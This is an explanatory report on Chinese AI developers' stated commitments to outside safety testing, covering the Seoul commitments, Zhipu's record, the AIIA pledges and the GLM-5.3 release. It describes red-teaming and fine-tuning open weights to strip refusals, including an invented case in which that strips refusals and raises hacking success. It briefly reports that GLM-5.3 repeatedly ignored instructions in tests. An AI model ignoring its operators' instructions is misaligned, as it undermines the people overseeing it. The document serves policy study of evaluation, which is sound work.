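# Chinese AI developers' stated positions on third-party safety evaluation

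## What third-party safety evaluation is, and who makes and tests AI models in China

In a third-party safety evaluation, a body independent of an AI model's developer tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Such evaluations mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They address large-scale harms from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Policy documents often group these harms under the term "systemic risk".

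Several Chinese companies now make models of this class, many of which anyone can download for free. Since May 2024, when the Beijing company Zhipu signed international safety commitments in Seoul, Chinese developers and officials have made several promises and proposals related to outside testing. The value of such a promise depends on the kind of test and the terms under which it is done.

### What an evaluation measures

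Evaluators test for three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing the code to exploit it. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. Safeguard testing measures how well a model's protections hold up against attack, mainly through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. These terms follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators that does not include China.

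Capability is hard to measure because a model's default settings can hide it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a biology test, even if it could answer them correctly. The network therefore tells evaluators to try to draw out a model's abilities before they score it.

Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Others, called guardrails, are filters that the developer runs around a hosted model, and a downloaded copy does not include them. Testing the company's own chatbot can therefore give quite different results from testing the downloaded model, even though they are nominally the same product.

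Developers combine these tests under a safety framework, their published rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading, mostly American developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that such frameworks typically have one stage for capabilities and another for mitigations, and that outsiders can help with both.

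Evaluation is also narrower than auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" as checking whether a specific claim by a company is true, and an "audit" as combining evaluation and verification, with deep access to non-public information. Little outside work so far, in any country, goes as far as verification. One reason the paper gives is that companies have rarely made claims specific enough to check.

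### Who does the testing

A developer knows its model best and can test it at every stage of training, but it also wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. An internal audit team with some independence from the product side does not remove this pressure, and its work is not third-party evaluation.

A paid outside body has less at stake in the launch than the developer does, but payment can still bias its evaluation. Its fee should not depend on the result, and even with a fixed fee, a tester that hopes for another contract or access to the next model has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients helped make audits a formality. They list other sources of funding, including insurers, industry levies and funds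 administered by a regulator, but concede that there is little evidence on how well these work.

State bodies may have powers that no contractor has. China's internet regulator can prevent a generative AI service from being offered to the public. The American and British government institutes cannot block a release, but they have found problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed. States also bring their own interests to the work, and these may have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

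The remaining evaluators are uninvited outsiders: academics, customers, rivals or foreign governments that test whatever is publicly available. Nobody can veto such a test, but the tester usually knows little about how the developer trained the model and can test it only after its release. One organisation can fit two of these descriptions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, is a state body, but it was also an outsider that needed no invitation from DeepSeek when it evaluated the company's V4 Pro model in April 2026, the month the model was first released.

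### Access, and what open weights change

A tester with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its training or its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish two deeper levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) and see what changes.

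*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that rare failures are hard to find by questioning a model alone, and that many of the better techniques need the weights or the ability to fine-tune. Black-box testing is still useful, and it can reveal a good deal about the worst a model could do if the developer also supplies a version with the refusals and filters removed. Testers also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations run for more than 20 business days. The main drawbacks of deeper access for the developer are the risk of leaks and the staff time required, though Charnock and colleagues think safeguards common in other industries can deal with most of these problems.

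Open weights disrupt this scheme. A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission or filters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight models, stresses their practical appeal to users, who can adapt the models and keep their data private. Any competent laboratory also gets white-box access on the day of release, which most paid testers of closed models never get. The laboratory can train away the model's refusals and measure what the model does without them, but an attacker can do the same.

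Before release, outsiders can test a model only if its developer gives them access, because the weights are on the developer's machines. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a release of weights is final. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "cannot be contained" after release, and that others can fine-tune them to get around the built-in safeguards. A company that hosts its model can respond to a bad finding by tightening a filter or switching the service off, but if it has also published the weights, these measures affect only its own service, and any other fix has to wait for the next version. The most important test of an open-weight model is therefore the one before release, which outsiders cannot run by themselves. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its deployment.

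### Six questions to ask of any outside test

"Independently tested" can describe arrangements that have very little in common. Six questions separate them:

1. Who tests the model?
2. Who chooses the tester, and who pays?
3. At what stage does the test take place: during training, shortly before release, or afterwards?
4. With what access does the tester work?
5. Who decides whether the results come out, and in what form?
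6. What follows from a bad result?

Outside tests that use non-public information are usually done under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that the public sometimes does not learn who the tester was. A reader who sees only favourable reports cannot tell whether there were also unfavourable ones.

The evidence on consequences is the least encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from the previous three and a half years and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems privately, which the count would miss, but private fixes do little to help outsiders decide whether to trust a model.

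An invented example shows how the questions work together. A company called Lanhe plans to release an open-weight model on 1 June. On 20 May it hires a university laboratory, for a fixed fee, to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The laboratory tests the model through Lanhe's ordinary online service, with the guardrails on. The model completes 4 of 50 hacking tasks and refuses most of the rest. Under the contract, Lanhe approves any public text, and it issues a one-page summary. Lanhe releases the model on 1 June, as it would have with any score, because nobody had agreed on one that would stop the release. A week later, a researcher abroad downloads the model and trains it to stop refusing, and it completes 23 of the 50 tasks.

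Lanhe can truthfully say that a third party tested its model before release. But Lanhe also chose and paid the tester, limited it to black-box access behind filters, controlled what was published and faced no consequences. The researcher abroad had deep access and could publish freely, but tested the model too late to affect its release. Both numbers are correct. Four out of 50 is roughly what a user of Lanhe's own service could manage, and 23 is what anyone with the hardware and some skill could manage.

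### The developers and the testing bodies

Nine companies account for most of the Chinese side of the subject:

- Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM models. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that its GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself.
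- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, surprised the world with an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, as Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* dates the preview of its current flagship to 24 April 2026 and the official version to 13 August, both with open weights.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Within a day of its release in July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 led a well-known coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).
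- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models.
- ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language models and video generators.
- StepFun, also from Shanghai, makes the Step models.

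The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the state's internet regulator and chief online censor. Public generative AI services must register with it before launch. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, judged that if China ever blocked a model over safety, the CAC would probably do it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has tested AI products since 2018 and manages an industry alliance, the AIIA. Technical standards come largely from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

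Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that builds and tests AI models. Its SALAD-Bench, a standard set of test questions, checks whether models will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, among other harms. The laboratory can act as a third party only when it tests models built by other developers.

Concordia AI is a "Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance", according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a Singapore government profile of its founder. It runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and in November 2026 it published an evaluation of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is a regular English-language source on the field, so Concordia reports on developments in which it takes part.

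### Safety or security

All of these organisations use the word anquan (安全), which means both safety and security. The context often shows which is meant, but it is unclear in a sentence that recurs in Communist Party language, which says that China must ensure that AI is "anquan, reliable and controllable". If anquan means safety here, AI should not malfunction or hurt people, and its operators should be able to stop it. If it means security, the state should control the technology itself and face no threat from it, and "controllable" refers to control by the country rather than by the operator. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, citing the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan, reports that the Party has historically meant mainly security.

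The tests also reflect this double meaning. FlagEval, a testing platform from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a "Safety and values" category that covers both whether a model produces material useful for cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". A developer could therefore fulfill a promise of anquan testing by testing for political content, without testing for risks involving weapons or loss of control. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key aspects of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

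But not every use of the word is a euphemism for censorship. The risks listed in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 include easier access to biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over advanced AI, as well as bias and misinformation. Some translators use both English words, as Jeffrey Ding does when he writes "Safety/Security" in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

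## Zhipu and the Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies to assess and limit the most severe risks from their models. Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that began six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. The sixteen initial signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu is the only Chinese company listed in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

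### How Zhipu came to sign alone

Singer (2025), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised the text needed support from the world's second centre of frontier AI. He does not name the companies or report their answers, but cautions that their absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest.

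Singer writes that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because a policy with traceable Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Chinese companies may likewise have preferred to wait for a Chinese text, and 17 of them signed one in December 2024. This is a guess based on that pattern, and it does not explain why Zhipu did not wait. Singer ranks Zhipu third in market share among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses, so it was a substantial company but not a dominant one.

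In a statement for the British announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that artificial general intelligence could transform many parts of life and that this made it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures" to align AI with human values. He did not mention outside testing or the safety framework that Zhipu had just promised to publish. Most of the other companies' statements were about as general. Of the Chinese commentators whom the UK government quoted, only Brian Tse of Concordia AI mentioned third-party evaluators, and he said he looked forward to working with them.

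### What the text requires on outside testing

The commitments have a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The wording below follows AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official document.

The preamble has the firmest language on outside testing. The companies affirm that they will implement current best practices. The first listed, with no "as appropriate" attached, is "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models for severe and novel threats. However, the text does not define "external", so a contractor that depends on the developer for most of its income would presumably count. It also does not specify when the red-teaming should happen or who should see the results. The list also includes incentives for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. A company can satisfy this item with a bounty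 programme for products already on the market.

Under Paragraph I, companies "will" assess the risks of their models over each model's whole life, including before deployment. The verb is weaker for outside evaluations. Assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent third-party evaluators, home governments, and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate.

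A signatory commits to little under this sentence, because it only has to consider existing results. A company that has never let an outsider test its model has no outside results to consider, and it can argue that no outside test was appropriate. If a company commissions a test and the result is bad, it should take that into account, but it may still decide that other evidence matters more.

There was a case for loose wording in 2024. The preamble refers to the "evolving state of the science" and allows companies to change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised this flexibility in the British announcement. A strict testing duty would also have raised the question of who was competent to do the tests, which the text does not answer. But when a signatory does no outside testing, readers cannot tell whether it has broken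 its commitment or used the flexibility the text allows.

#### Home governments

The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Under paragraph I, a home government's evaluation is one of the outside results that a company should consider. Under paragraph II, companies should define their risk thresholds (the levels of risk they would not tolerate) with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". Under paragraph VII, companies should share with such actors the details that are too sensitive to publish.

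A test by a Chinese state body therefore counts as an external evaluation for Zhipu, just as a test by CAISI does for OpenAI. The commitments do not require Zhipu to let foreign institutes test its models, though it could invite the British institute to do so as an independent evaluator or as one of its trusted actors. This was probably the only arrangement that companies from rival states could all sign. It also makes the commitment ambiguous, because anquan, the Chinese term for what is tested, can mean either safety or security.

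China's government made no matching promise. On the second day of the summit, ministers issued a statement in which countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, but not China, although its representatives attended in person and took part in the day's discussions. Under Paragraph II of the companies' commitments, companies should align their thresholds with relevant international agreements "to which their home governments are party". If the 27 countries had later agreed common thresholds without China, that clause would not have applied them to Zhipu.

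#### The duty to explain

Paragraph VIII comes closest to requiring disclosure about outside testing. Companies must explain "how, if at all," external actors such as governments, civil society and academics are involved in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the safety framework, and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all," a company that involves no external actors can comply by saying so.

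Even a statement that "we involve no outsiders" is useful, because it gives a company's customers and critics something definite to work with, which silence does not. Paragraph VII in AGORA's copy of the commitments contains a wider exception, which lets companies withhold information when they judge that publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society.

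#### The framework that carries the rest

Each signatory promised, without qualification, to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the company's risk thresholds and explain the role of outsiders. In Paragraph IV, signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping that promise if it has published no thresholds.

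The definition of "frontier AI" also gives developers a way to avoid the commitments, which apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In 2024, a developer that trailed the leaders could argue that it did not yet have such a model. Zhipu can hardly argue this now. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, its flagship of August 2026, reports 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

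### MiniMax and 01.AI

Two more Chinese companies joined the commitments on 7 February 2025. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records only that additional organisations were added that day. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, which makes open-source language models, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

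MiniMax and 01.AI signed the promise to publish a framework on a Friday, and the Paris summit began the following Monday. That left them one weekend before the deadline in the text. Nobody could reasonably have expected them to meet it, and it is fair to allow them some months more.

Ten days earlier, Singer had hoped that a wave of Chinese signatures in Paris would lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus. These two signatures were a modest step in that direction. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot did not sign, so the companies that make most of the leading Chinese models never took on the Seoul text's specific duty to publish thresholds.

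### Whether the frameworks appeared

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, indexes the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories after the 2025 additions, and 12 of the 20 have published a policy. The index lists six signatories that had not published one as of December 2025: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American company Inflection AI, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR does not count as full frameworks.

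All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, though they were not the only signatories to miss it. Joining late does not explain this well, because Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, and both published safety frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. In the questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", some 16 months after the deadline. The GLM-5.3 model card, from August, does not mention a framework.

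When asked, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable and safe, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. This position is common among developers and not absurd, but the Seoul text had already addressed the problem by letting companies publish a framework and revise it later.

There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute does not grade either company, and METR's list is a year old, so it would not show a framework that either company published on its own website during 2026. The list also covers only frameworks, so it cannot show whether either company has let an outsider test a model. No outside evaluator is on record for either company under the Seoul commitments.

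### Whether anyone outside tested Zhipu's models

One question in the same questionnaire was whether companies had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model for dangerous capabilities or propensities before release. "Independent" meant having no financial or governance ties to the company. Of the five companies that answered, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes and named testers. Zhipu said no, so it did not receive the follow-up questions about the testers' access, time and right to publish.

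Zhipu's answer may not be about GLM-4.6, the model listed on the form, because some companies answered for newer models than the ones listed for them. The answer also does not prove that Zhipu breached the commitments. Zhipu could have used external red-teamers with financial ties to it, or brought them in after release, and still have satisfied the preamble. Its record on outside testing is poor but arguably consistent with the text of the commitments, though it did not do what it had promised on the framework.

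Zhipu did report that, before release, it had itself fine-tuned its model on dangerous tasks in one or two high-risk domains to see how capable the model could become. This is a useful test for an open-weight developer. OpenAI did not run it for GPT-5.5, whose weights are not public. Zhipu also deserves some credit for answering the survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and gave it a D- for safety frameworks, up from an F in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The higher grade is odd because Zhipu still had no framework, and the reviewers attributed it largely to Chinese regulation. Zhipu got an F for risk assessment both times.

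#### GLM-5.3

The best test of Zhipu's follow-through came on 14 August 2026, when the company presented GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds.

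Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, on schedule. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Zhipu said it had used the extra time for a comprehensive safety assessment. The company did not name an outside assessor or say what result would have delayed the release further. The new licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars that want to offer the model as a service to others. The requirement does not cover small criminal groups, which would be unlikely to comply anyway.

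Outsiders did take part in the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in "intensive red-teaming trials". It reports that the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects developed by others. These findings show how capable GLM-5.3 is and may have helped defenders a good deal, but they don't measure how easily someone could use the model for attacks or remove its refusals. Tsinghua's independence is also doubtful, because Zhipu grew out of the university.

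The model card has the same gap. Two outside organisations, Artificial Analysis and Proximal, ran some of the tests reported in it, and both measured how well the model works. The card contains no safety results, though it includes the remark that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent between versions. The thresholds in paragraph II are meant for this kind of unexpected gain. If Zhipu had published a limit for cyber capability, outsiders could have seen whether GLM-5.3 had crossed it and whether two weeks of extra work were enough.

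Zhipu's leaders may see the release itself as the answer. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Tang Jie, argued in July that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers. Applied to testing, this would mean that anyone may examine the model without an invitation. Irregular, a security company that had tested models for OpenAI and Meta before their release, did examine GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result that Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. The report appeared in late October, two months after the weights were released. Zhipu had acknowledged in August that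 it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

### The six questions

| Question | Under the Seoul text | In Zhipu's practice up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Third-party evaluators, home governments or other bodies, none of them compulsory | No independent tester before release, by its own answer in the 2026 survey; universities and security firms worked with GLM-5.3 |
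| Who chooses and pays? | Open, so in effect the company | Zhipu selected the partners; any payment is not public |
| At what stage? | Risk assessment before deployment, with no stage set for outside tests | Partners before the weights came out, Irregular afterwards |
| With what access? | Open | Controlled environments for partners, full weights for everyone from 28 August |
| Who decides on publication? | The company, under a general duty of transparency with exceptions | Zhipu published capability scores; Irregular published its own findings |
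| What follows from a bad result? | No deployment if risks stay above the company's own thresholds | No published thresholds; a delay of two weeks for GLM-5.3 |

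## The Chinese industry's safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), six voluntary promises about how they build, test and describe their models. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed the Seoul text. The companies promised to red-team their models before every release but did not promise to let outsiders do it.

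### Who wrote the text and who signed it

The commitments appeared under the name of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), but CAICT drafted them, according to its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT is the alliance's secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to a CAICT statement reposted by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). CAICT belongs to MIIT, so the commitments have the ministry's backing, although it did not issue them.

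AIIA has existed since 2017, and its members include many of China's leading technology companies and universities. It had tried self-regulation before, with a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019 that was also fairly general (New America, *Translation*, 2019). Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that pledge and to proposals from AIIA working groups. The 2024 commitments could also become firmer rules, and CAICT has since begun work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. However, the CAC, not MIIT, has the power to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market.

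The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories by their registered names, some of which are unfamiliar. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business. Together with Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, they make up seven of the nine main Chinese developers. Moonshot and StepFun did not sign. The other ten signatories are:

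- Huawei
- 01.AI
- Ant Group, the payments company
- iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition
- SenseTime and Megvii, which became known for computer vision
- Fourth Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses
- 360, a security company
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. Most of them are not known for frontier models. Some are better placed to test other companies' models than to build their own, and Qi An Xin later worked with Zhipu on GLM-5.3.

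### The six promises

The Chinese phrases quoted here for the first five commitments come from a version CAICT published in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that these five did not change between the two versions.

Under the first commitment, which covers organisation, each company names a person responsible for safety and keeps an in-house team (内部设有专业团队, "a professional team is set up internally") to assess risks. It also defines 安全风险基线 ("safety risk baselines"), which the official English version calls "realistic", though the Chinese is closer to "suited to actual needs". A baseline could work like a risk threshold in the Seoul text, but the companies do not have to publish it, and the commitment does not specify what happens if a model fails to meet it.

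Under the same commitment, companies take 相应的安全措施 ("appropriate safety measures") when they open-source a model. Singer counts this among the differences from the Seoul commitments and notes that Chinese products are especially competitive in open source. The addition is sensible, but the text gives no examples of such measures.

The second commitment is 开展模型安全测试 ("carry out model safety testing"). Before a company releases or updates a model, a 专业性的仿真测试团队 ("professional simulation-testing team") subjects it to 红队测试 ("red-team testing"). This is stricter on timing than the Seoul clause on red-teaming, which names no stage, but looser on what testers should look for. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Checking whether a model gives sound medical advice would fit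 this description well. Singer describes both sets of commitments as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese testing clause does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or any other severe threat.

The double meaning of anquan adds to the uncertainty, because a company could count its political content tests as red-teaming. The China Media Project interprets the commitments in light of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, to which 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed. Those standards require developers to red-team with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. They list 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

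This is good evidence of what many of the signatories do when they red-team a model for the regulator, but weaker evidence of what they promised in December. The sixth commitment also covers AI that people cannot control, which has little to do with censorship.

The third and fourth commitments are mostly conventional information security. They commit companies to protecting their training data against 数据投毒 ("data poisoning", the planting of harmful or false material), encrypting operational data, and preventing models from leaking trade secrets or users' files. Companies also commit to running regular 安全渗透测试 ("security penetration tests") on the hardware and software that run their models, and to preparing for incidents. Companies often hire outside specialists for penetration tests, but these tests look for ways to break into a company's own systems and don't measure how well its model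 could help someone break into other systems.

The fifth commitment is to 主动披露安全治理实践举措 ("proactively disclose safety governance practices"). Companies agree to explain what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, and to inform the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other channels. A company could meet this commitment without publishing test results.

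The sixth commitment is on 前沿安全研究 ("frontier safety research"). Companies promise to assess risks in new applications, especially AI agents and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls robots or other machines), and to share their findings. The risks listed are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", the last being the text's closest reference to loss of human control. The commitment does not require companies to hold back a model if the findings are worrying.

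### Outside testing, compared with Seoul

None of the six commitments mentions third-party evaluators, government testers or external red-teaming. The closest passage is in the preamble, where the companies accept 社会各界监督 ("supervision by all sectors of society"). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) includes a pledge to "enable external oversight" in its summary of the commitments. But the commitments don't give outsiders access to any model, so outsiders can oversee only what a company chooses to disclose.

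The second commitment, on testing, does not rule out outsiders. It requires only a professional team for red-teaming, whereas the first requires an internal team for risk assessment. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a university laboratory to red-team its model or by using only its own staff.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "Internal and external", for severe and novel threats, at no fixed stage | By a professional team, before every release or update |
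| Results of outside evaluations | Companies should consider them "as appropriate" | No clause |
| Risk limits | Thresholds in a published framework; no deployment if risks stay above them | "Realistic" baselines; no duty to publish them or to stop |
| Information for the public | Capabilities and limitations of models | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations and potential risks |
| Role of outsiders | Companies explain "how, if at all," they involve them | No clause |

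The last row matters because a Seoul signatory that uses no outside testers should at least say so, while a company that signed only the Chinese text can keep silent on the subject without breaking any promise. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance signed only the Chinese text. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both texts.

Singer suggests that the commitments contain no red lines, or limits that would stop a release, because China's government wants AI to lift the economy and does not want to appear to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This may explain the missing limits, but not why the text doesn't mention outside testers. An outside test with no binding consequences would have placed little burden on the companies. CAICT already had a model in the Seoul text, and Singer finds the wording so similar in places that he believes Seoul directly inspired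 the Chinese version.

### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

The commitments had no deadline, but CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, referring to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are safety frameworks with limits for dangerous capabilities, so CAICT was evidently interested in more than content control.

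The results appeared in July on a website run by CAICT and AIIA. CAICT counts 43 practices from 18 companies, covering the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. If each practice came from a single company, the companies averaged fewer than three practices each across six commitments. By January 2026 the commitments had 22 signatories, so at least four had disclosed nothing in that round. Concordia AI found the entries brief and "relatively generic", with little detail on what individual companies did.

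Neither CAICT nor Concordia AI mentions an outside tester in its account of the disclosures. One of the 18 companies may have named one in its own entry, but outside testing was clearly not a main theme. The disclosures are the companies' own descriptions of their work, and in January 2026 CAICT, which had collected them, acknowledged that somebody should check them. It suggested that the industry could in future use 沙盒验证 ("sandbox verification", checks in a closed test environment) and 三方合作 ("third-party cooperation"), partly to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice.

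CAICT knew how such testing works elsewhere. The same report describes METR's evaluations of models with Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and a Singaporean pilot scheme that tested AI systems from companies in several countries. It gives no Chinese example of either kind. The obstacles it lists are that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. These are real problems, but American developers and testers had not solved them either when they began to work together.

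In the CAICT report's examples from Chinese signatories, China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks, Tencent has built a tool that scans AI infrastructure for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and runs penetration tests on it. These examples fit the first, third and fourth commitments well. But CAICT uses OpenAI as its example of how a company should decide which frontier risks are acceptable. This choice is significant because CAICT had reason to show its signatories in a good light. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for helping with the report.

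ChinAI reports that CAICT has since launched a 2026 round of its own safety evaluations, which it runs with AIIA. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 cited the commitments alongside China's AI Safety Governance Framework, although it still counted only 17 companies.

### The dispute over a "second round"

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented a new version of the text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework (中国人工智能安全承诺框架), together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The new English title added "Security" to "Safety", while the Chinese title still used the single word 安全.

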